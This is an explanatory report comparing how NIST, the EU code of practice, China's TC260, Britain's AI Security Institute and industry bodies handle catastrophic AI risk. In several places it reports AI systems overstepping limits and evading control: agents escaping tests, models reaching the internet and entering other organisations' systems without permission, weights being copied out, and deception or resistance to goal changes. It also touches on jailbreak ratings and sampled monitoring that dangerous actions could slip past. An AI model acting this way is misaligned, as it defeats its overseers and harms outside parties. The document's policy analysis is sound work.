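NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, which is the only reason weapons come first. In the public draft, NIST asked readers whether to group the risks into technical faults, misuse and effects on society, and it took comments until June 2024. The final version doesn't group them this way. Weapons are clearly a catastrophic risk, and cyberattacks can be. Most of the other ten are harms that already occur.

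NIST left out loss of control because it included only risks that already had an empirical basis, not "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". This rule keeps speculation out of a practical document, but it also means that a catastrophic risk can be listed only after warning signs have appeared. The section on weapons shows how quickly the evidence can change. It cites studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered. In 2025, several developers could no longer rule out that their models would give novices such help. Agents have also escaped from tests, so loss of control now meets NIST's criterion better than it did.

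Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile. They mostly concern four subjects that a public working group chose: governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents. Companies can choose which actions, if any, to adopt.

### The misuse guidance and the consortium

NIST's closest approach to catastrophic risk is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, issued in draft in July 2024 and again in January 2025. The guidance is for developers of models powerful enough to serve both useful and very harmful ends. It takes them through seven objectives:

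1. Before building a model, anticipate how people could misuse it, for instance by studying a similar existing model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from theft.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Deploy the model only once the risk is under control.
6. Watch for misuse after release, and respond to it.
7. Publish enough for outsiders to judge the work.

The second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. It was much more specific than the 2023 framework, but still left each developer to decide how much risk was too much.

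The misuse guidance also covered only part of the danger that the government had identified. President Biden's 2023 executive order defined dual-use models by three examples of dangerous ability: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Guidance on misuse covers the first two well but hardly addresses the third, because misuse requires a person who intends harm, and an agent could break out of a test without anyone asking it to.

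The institute's consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, universities, civil-society groups and the Partnership on AI. Each member signed a research agreement with NIST. Members only advised NIST, which wrote the documents itself. The five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security. Three of these subjects (capability evaluations, red teaming and security) bear directly on catastrophic risk, a larger share than in ISO's catalogue.

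In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that a new version of the agreement had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and included a request for members to help reduce "ideological bias". The consortium later dropped "Safety" from its name.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. Biological and chemical weapons are standard concerns about catastrophe, so catastrophic risk remained part of the centre's work. Loss of control, which was harder to demonstrate in 2025, lost more priority than those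 risks did.

The second change came in September 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) calls the instruction an executive order and describes NASA's rush to comply. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

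The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Britain's AI Security Institute was using the name by 12 October 2026. The government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the new name does not mean that the centre has taken up the older question of systems far more capable than people.

CAISI's resources and leadership matter more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). ABC News also reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials at the centre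 were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think it could bring more money and influence.

By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and Congress had begun to ask why. This seriously weakens outside checking, because developers have less to fear from a test if the public never sees the result.

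### What the American centre still publishes

The centre has kept writing about methods, and early in 2026 it took comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, which NIST describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a separate post, NIST observed that many evaluations come without a precise account of what they measured, let alone of whether the measurement was valid.

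The most relevant draft for catastrophic risk is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much a model improves people's ability to do something compared with the tools they already have, and it is central to judging whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

Small trials give imprecise estimates of a model's uplift. Suppose 50 volunteers try a harmless laboratory task with only the internet and five succeed, while 15 of another 50 succeed with a model's help. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would be about 15 to 25 points. A developer that wants to describe its model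 as harmless could run the smaller trial and quote the bottom of the range. Guidance on the size and reporting of trials would make that harder, though someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

NIST has also worked on AI incidents. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 400 people. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the workshop report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and AI systems' "unintended actions". Including unintended actions brings loss of control closer to NIST's usual subjects. Under its new name, the centre has since published key practices for dealing with incidents in training and evaluation (NIST), the stages that the Partnership on AI's checklist for closed development largely leaves unmonitored.

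### How the EU wrote its code

The AI Act's duties on "systemic risk" apply only to the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act only outlines these duties, so it requires the Commission's AI Office to organise a code of practice.

Drafting of the EU code began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission later put the number at more than 1,000. Participants included model providers, small firms, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, among them Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Participants commented on three drafts but had no vote.

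The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline, but the whole process took only slightly longer (40 weeks) than ISO's votes and comment period alone. This is good evidence that a public authority can produce a detailed text on frontier AI quickly if it has a law to implement and can settle arguments itself. It is weaker evidence that the participants agreed, because the process didn't require them to show agreement.

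### What the safety and security chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, and names four such risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
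- **Cyber offence:** help with sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Both standard cases of catastrophic risk are therefore mandatory subjects. The entry on loss of control lists possible sources, such as deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and automated improvement of AI models.

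A provider that signs the chapter has to do the following:

1. **Write a framework.** It sets out how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, and at what points during development it will run lighter tests. The AI Office receives a copy.
2. **Identify the risks.** Besides the four above, the provider must look for others, considering public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
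3. **Analyse each one.** It gathers existing evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and severe it would be.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The provider compares the result with criteria it has written in advance, leaving a margin for error. The criteria normally include measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached.
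5. **Act on the answer.** It adds safeguards and protects the model from theft. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model.
6. **Report.** The AI Office receives a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on the market, and further reports on serious incidents.

A provider has two days to file a first incident report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A model that copies its own weights out of the company counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. This is one of the few provisions in these texts under which loss of control triggers a duty with a deadline.

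The chapter takes its short list of dangers from frontier safety frameworks and its wider search from general risk management, so it combines the strengths that Ziosi and colleagues found in each tradition.

The EU code of practice shares a weakness with ISO 31000, because it lets providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. It does not specify, for example, how much help with a pathogen is too much. But the AI Office can read a provider's criteria and challenge them, whereas nobody has that power over a company that merely follows ISO 31000.

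Providers must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators, but they can go without if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. Few people can test models for biological weapons risks or deception, so the second exception could apply often. A more basic gap is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. A research model that a company never offers to customers may fall outside them, however dangerous it is.

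### What changed between drafts, and who signed

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: the four in the final text, the automation of AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The final text mentions automated research only as a possible source of loss of control. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider, and civil-society groups protested. The final version requires providers to consider fundamental rights when they search for further risks, but discrimination is still not on the compulsory list.

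Critics who say governance bodies focus on present harms and neglect catastrophic risk would have predicted the opposite. An innocent explanation is that the Act already covers discrimination through its rules on high-risk systems. But those rules depend on JTC 21's standards, which are late, and legislators have since postponed the rules. So the people who wanted the code to cover discrimination lost more than they could have known in 2025.

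Some duties about catastrophic risk also became looser. The third draft tied protection against theft to a level on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The final text lets providers define their own security goal, though they must plan for outside attackers and insiders. Safety and security commitments fell from 16 to ten, partly because the chairs merged some. Companies had more chances than others to argue for such changes, as Corporate Europe Observatory complained, but the drafts alone do not show who caused each change.

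By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories were small firms with no model large enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

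xAI's choice is informative, because it accepted the duties on catastrophic risk and rejected those on transparency and copyright. For at least one developer, then, catastrophic risk was not the sticking point. Refusing to sign does not release a company from the Act, and it has to show by some other means that it meets the same duties. The Commission can fine providers that break them, whether or not they signed.

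### China's framework and the standards after it

China's National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. A second version followed a year later. China's national computer emergency centre led work on it with research institutes and companies.

The first version is blunter about loss of control than anything from NIST. It warns that AI could in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It also warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and it recommends keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data.

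The second version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It also proposed grading AI risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. Grading by intelligence is a step towards treating frontier models as a separate class. But the framework is a policy statement that includes no test for self-replication or knowledge of pathogens and sets no level at which a developer must stop.

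TC260 has shown that it can write exact limits when it wants to. Its standard on basic security for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025, along with two others on training data and its labelling. The security standard covers 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses.

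The standard sets numerical pass marks, which ISO's committee has avoided. A provider samples answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. These pass marks would be far too lenient for catastrophic risk. If the 500 questions were about making nerve agents, a model could answer 25 of them and still pass.

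An earlier version of these rules, from February 2024, advised providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but included no test for them. So the first standards to follow the framework set measurable rules for the content risks in the framework, but mostly only warn about weapons and loss of control.

In China, the obstacle is hard to explain by a lack of political will alone or a lack of measurement alone. The state is willing to block products, since it requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. It has accepted rough measurements for political content and could probably accept them for biological knowledge too.

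The table compares the three governments' texts on catastrophic risk alone, together with the laws behind them.

| Question | NIST | EU code | TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name the risk? | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control hardly at all | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation | Weapons and loss of control |
| Does it say how to assess it? | A general process, with more exact methods in draft | Yes, from tests during development to monitoring after release | Criteria for grading risks, but no tests of dangerous abilities |
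| Does it set a requirement or threshold? | No, only recommendations | Requirements for the process; the provider sets the limits | No; the numerical limits are for content |
| Does it provide for an outside check? | No check on whether companies follow it | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | Not for these risks; officials review content |
| Does it attach a consequence to failure? | No | Fines under the AI Act | Not for these risks; a service that fails on content can be refused registration |

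### Britain's plan to turn practice into standards

Britain has a large AI testing institute, founded in November 2023, but no law like the EU's or framework like NIST's. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published just before that autumn's summit, already named misuse and loss of control as risks for developers to manage. The institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its staff describe the new remit as clearer and more focused. The government told it to leave out bias and free speech and to concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, giving present harms lower priority, as the EU code does.

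On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it would help write the missing technical detail. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that models have outpaced several of the practices developers use to control them, and that risks now arise while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers to establish best practice "that could later inform formal technical standards". This is close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

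The AI Security Institute has relevant experience. It tests models before release, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It also belongs to a network of government bodies from the EU and nine countries, including the United States but not China. The network completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The institute has had to learn about containment itself, and in October it described changes to the security of its tests of dangerous capabilities and the work still to do (AI Security Institute).

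However, the institute states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It could hardly do so, because it has no legal power even to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that its access depends on the companies' goodwill. This dependence gives it a reason to avoid recommending anything a leading developer would refuse to do.

Five weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The rules lack, among other things, a definition of acceptable risk, a legal right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reports, and a power to stop. Best practice could help define several of these, but only Parliament can create the powers.

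ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months to publish a formal standard, so if the institute submitted a finished practice in the middle of 2027, the standard would appear between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2030. Parliament could shorten the wait by requiring developers to follow the institute's current methods, much as the EU used a code instead of a standard.

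## What frontier developers' own bodies have written and promised

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Developers know more about the newest models than anyone else, and since 2023 they have published guidance on them through their own association. In September 2026 three developers were planning a body to set standards for the industry, and six companies promised President Trump that they would bring in outside auditors. These efforts mostly address the right subjects, namely weapons, cyberattacks and agents that escape control, but it is much harder for competitors to agree on a limit that could stop one of them from releasing a product.

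### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" (Frontier Model Forum), while the Partnership on AI gets almost half its revenue from philanthropic funders.

The founding announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, limits membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and are willing to contribute to joint work. It defines frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this excludes every existing model. The founders evidently meant something looser, but outsiders cannot tell from the definition who qualifies.

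The founders wanted to reduce "a wide range of potential risks" and to support uses of AI such as detecting cancer and adapting to climate change. The Forum now limits itself to significant risks to public safety and national security, so its mandate excludes discrimination and privacy. It identifies good practice, supports the writing of standards, funds and promotes research, and helps companies and governments share information.

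The Forum's publications reflect its narrower aim. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 24 issue briefs, technical reports and research updates. Seven of the titles refer to biological, chemical or nuclear dangers, and none of the 24 refers to bias, privacy or jobs. By contrast, ISO's AI committee had 92 documents, none of them on frontier AI, although titles are only a rough guide to contents.

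The Forum gives less attention to loss of control than to weapons. No title mentions it, and the closest brief, from January 2026, is about whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Another brief covers adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. This is a security problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but also a commercial one for the Forum's members.

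### Shared methods without shared limits

The Forum's main documents are a series of technical reports on developers' frontier safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. By the following April, 12 major developers had one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's introduction to the series. The first four reports take up the main parts of a framework in turn:

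- **Capability assessments (April 2025).** These are tests of whether a model could help with weapons or advanced cyberattacks, or is capable of some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour.
- **Risk taxonomy and thresholds (June 2025).** Developers sort the severe risks into types and decide what level of ability should trigger more safeguards or limits on development.
- **Mitigations (June 2025).** Developers combine several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its use, and check whether they hold up against skilled attackers.
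- **Third-party assessments (August 2025).** Outside organisations check a developer's models or practices.

A fifth report, from February 2026, is about advanced cyber risks.

The reports describe current practice and do not set thresholds that every member must follow. The Forum calls the first report "a snapshot of current practices" and acknowledges "significant variation" in how developers apply their frameworks. It says it wants to inform people about existing practices and support efforts to write standards.

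A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves open. Two developers both promise to add safeguards if a model gives novices "significant" help with a biological weapon. In a trial on harmless laboratory tasks, each finds that its model raises the volunteers' success rate by 25 percentage points. One developer counts anything over 10 points as significant, so it holds its model back. The other counts only increases over 40 points, so it releases its model. Both decisions are consistent with a description of current practice.

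The Forum has good reasons to describe practice before trying to standardise it. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that American safety standards often grow out of informal practice, and the Forum's reports give a later committee a starting point. The Forum also argues that common practices would let outsiders compare different developers' assurances.

But the Forum is badly placed to set the limit itself. A shared threshold would be an agreement among competitors about which products not to sell, and such agreements are suspect under American antitrust law. Members would also have to agree on a number knowing that it might soon stop one of them from selling a product. They can far more easily approve a description of what they all already do.

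Members signed a formal agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. If one developer discovers a way around its safeguards that probably works on its rivals' models too, it can warn them before criminals find the same method. This could reduce catastrophic risk without any threshold, but the agreement covers only members, and outsiders cannot easily judge how promptly companies share embarrassing news.

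The Forum has come closer to a common measure in its latest work. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a method for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score each one in four categories:

- how much capability an attacker gains
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
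- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

A trick that produces a slightly better scam email would therefore rate much lower than one that lets a beginner get working attack code from any model by pasting in a single sentence. Staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the method. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

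The ratings will help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but they do not commit anyone to withdraw a model whose safeguards have a very serious flaw. A later version could add such a rule fairly easily, since the hard part is agreeing on the scale.

### A formal American standard

The Forum also supports an attempt to write a formal standard. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American national standards body ANSI, invited companies, officials, academics and civil-society groups to join a new project called INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. ANSI accredits INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, to write American standards.

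The project covers the most advanced general-purpose systems and the distinct risks they may pose to public safety and security. ANSI gives advanced cyber threats and biological threats as examples. It does not list loss of control, although Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI, referred to "increasingly autonomous" systems when he explained the need for the work. The standard is meant to cover every stage of risk management, from finding a risk to treating it.

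Israni runs the company CertientAI. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, spoke for the project in ANSI's announcement, and ANSI chose him to moderate a July session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley centre produced the risk-management profile for general-purpose models, so the committee has ready access to a detailed text that already covers catastrophic risk.

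In June 2026 the project was still looking for participants, and ANSI mentioned no draft. It is too early to say whether the standard will contain requirements or only recommendations. It will go through a consensus procedure, which usually brings delays and compromises. But people who do not work for a frontier developer can help write it, which they cannot do in the Forum. ANSI's rules also require a balance of interests on its committees.

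The project matters beyond the United States because the same INCITS committee represents the country in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. If the INCITS committee finishes a standard on frontier risk, it could propose that text as the basis for an international standard. SC 42 members would then have a text to debate, which is much better than starting with only a title.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

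In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a faster and stronger approach, in which an American organisation would test the most powerful systems before their public release. He wrote that its funding would need to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", because it would have to attract excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

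Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. These powers depend on the law, which requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker cannot escape a fine by resigning. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

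The three companies at first wanted government involvement too. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled, which Stan attributes to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

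*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against a standards body. Huang objected more fundamentally, calling the warnings of AI leaders irresponsible and saying that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Both men also have commercial reasons to resist such a body. Meta competes with the three founders, and Nvidia sells chips that developers would buy more slowly if safety tests delayed their models.

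On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) revealed that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 lists four proposed functions:

1. Support tests by outside organisations before a model's release.
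2. Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
3. Spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made.
4. Certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, a small American government centre at NIST, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests, but nobody had settled how to divide the work.

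The companies also had not said how they would enforce the standards. FINRA membership is compulsory by law. Without a similar law, the authority's strongest penalty would be expulsion, and an expelled developer could go on selling its models. Expulsion could be expensive if customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on membership. But the authority would first have to become well enough known for them to care, and it would have to be willing to expel one of the three companies that fund it.

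The founders seem to want political influence and some technical independence, judging by the names under discussion in September. These included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The group had not approached all of them, so the list shows little more than whom it hoped to recruit.

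Someone who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation, which might not solve the problem. Three of the Forum's four founders would be starting a second body with overlapping aims three years after the first. The new body could best answer this doubt by having a power that the Forum lacks. Certifying auditors could be such a power if developers agreed to use only certified firms.

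### What six companies promised at the White House

Five days after that report, Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

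The accord takes up two pages, including the signatures. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes almost in full:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats are named as areas to cover. It also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
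2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the control teams and the auditors.

The clause on hacking responds to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. The accord therefore deals with an early form of loss of control, and applies during training as well as after release.

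The weak point is the phrase "operating as intended", since each company decides what it intends. For example, a developer's only control on its agents might be to inspect a random 1% of their actions for signs of hacking. The developer would pass if an auditor confirmed that the software inspects 1%, even though a single dangerous action would have a 99% chance of escaping inspection. The auditor could point this out, but the accord requires only that the control works as intended, not that it is good enough. A certificate for a management system has the same limitation.

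Meta and Nvidia had resisted a common standards body, yet both signed the accord. A likely reason is that the accord let every company keep its own standards. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Companies could work on a common minimum standard at those meetings or in the Frontier Model Forum's new technical committee.

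### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The timetable lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
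|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safeguards it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

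Dates make the promises much easier to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask all six companies whether they have hired an auditor, and "we are working on it" will no longer be an adequate answer. The Dumfries House Principles contain nothing as definite. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have also signed those principles, according to a BBC report cited in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

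However, the timetable oddly requires companies to hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee is due to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so it may have almost nothing to review at its first meeting. The standards are internal, so there could be six different minimums. The timetable also sets no date for an auditor to finish, so a company could meet every deadline and still be waiting for its first audit at the end of 2027.

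### Who audits the auditors

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. An auditor that hopes to keep its contract has a reason to be lenient, and none of the four layers defines what makes an auditor independent or competent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and regards the lack of an answer as a giant loophole. The question is fair, although Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them.

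Defenders can point out that companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. This works tolerably well in the United States because the law requires independent directors of a listed company to appoint its auditor, bars the auditor from selling the company many other services, and has a public oversight board inspect auditors' work. The accord borrows the board committee from this system, but not the restrictions on other business or the inspections.

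AI auditors also lack an equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use to value a warehouse or a debt. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even an honest auditor with full access could miss a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to test for.

Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a list of what outside evaluation would need to be credible. Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had all called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomes their call and sets five conditions, which the accord only partly meets.

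| Condition | In the accord's four layers |
|---|---|
| **Independence.** No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator or gives it other significant business, and no payment depends on the findings. | The auditor must be "independent", with no definition |
| **Different viewpoints.** Several organisations cover different risks and can report where they disagree. | One auditor is enough |
| **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access after a time-limited process for removing sensitive material. They can speak directly to the board. | The auditor reports to a board committee; publication is not mentioned |
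| **Protection.** Evaluators are safe from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions. | Nothing |
| **Access.** Evaluators see the same systems and data, and talk to the same staff, as senior employees doing comparable work. | Nothing specific |

The ban on other significant business would reduce how much money an auditor risks by criticising a developer. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million from a developer's safety audit and $20 million from advising the same company on tax and security. A harsh report would put $21 million at risk. An organisation that only evaluates models has less to lose, but it may need that one contract to survive, which is why the letter also calls for funding that continues after a harsh report.

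Access is probably the hardest condition for developers to accept. Someone with a senior employee's access could see unreleased models, training methods and internal arguments about whether to release a product. Companies will worry about leaks to competitors and foreign governments. The letter exempts customer and other third-party data and allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but it does not let a company hide a finding just because it is embarrassing.

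Many of the signatories run organisations that evaluate models, so they too have an interest in the rules. Others do not. Independent access is useful whichever harm an evaluator is looking for, and the letter drew an unusually wide range of signatories. Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, both signed it.

The AI Evaluator Forum has put some of its terms into a short standard, AEF-1. Its examples of early adoption come from three testing organisations: Transluce, for a study of mental health; METR, for a report on frontier risks; and SecureBio, which works on biological dangers. Evaluators can refuse work on worse terms, but they need developers to accept the standard's terms, and a company under the accord can still hire a less demanding evaluator.

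### How the plans compare

The table applies the five questions to catastrophic risk. For the two unfinished projects, it gives what their organisers have announced or discussed.

| | Names the risk? | Says how to assess it? | Requirement or threshold? | Outside check? | Consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Weapons, cyberattacks and some autonomous behaviour | Yes, by describing methods in use | No shared threshold | Describes such checks but does not require them | No |
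| **INCITS 594202x** | Cyber and biological threats | Planned | Not known | Not known | None unless a law or contract adds one |
| **Standards Authority** | No published text | Standards for testing planned | Criteria planned for which models need evaluation; no known limit on release | Certified auditors planned | Undecided |
| **White House accord** | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | No | Commitments on process; no threshold | Yes, by an auditor the company chooses | No |
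| **AI Evaluator Forum letter** | Only AI risks in general | No; it concerns the assessors | Conditions for independence and access | Yes, this is its purpose | No, though it calls for enforcement |

None of the public texts here sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop. All five also have blanks in the last column, and those blanks have drawn most of the criticism.

### Promises without penalties

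Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced any means of enforcing it. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive the public, for example by falsely claiming to have passed an independent audit.

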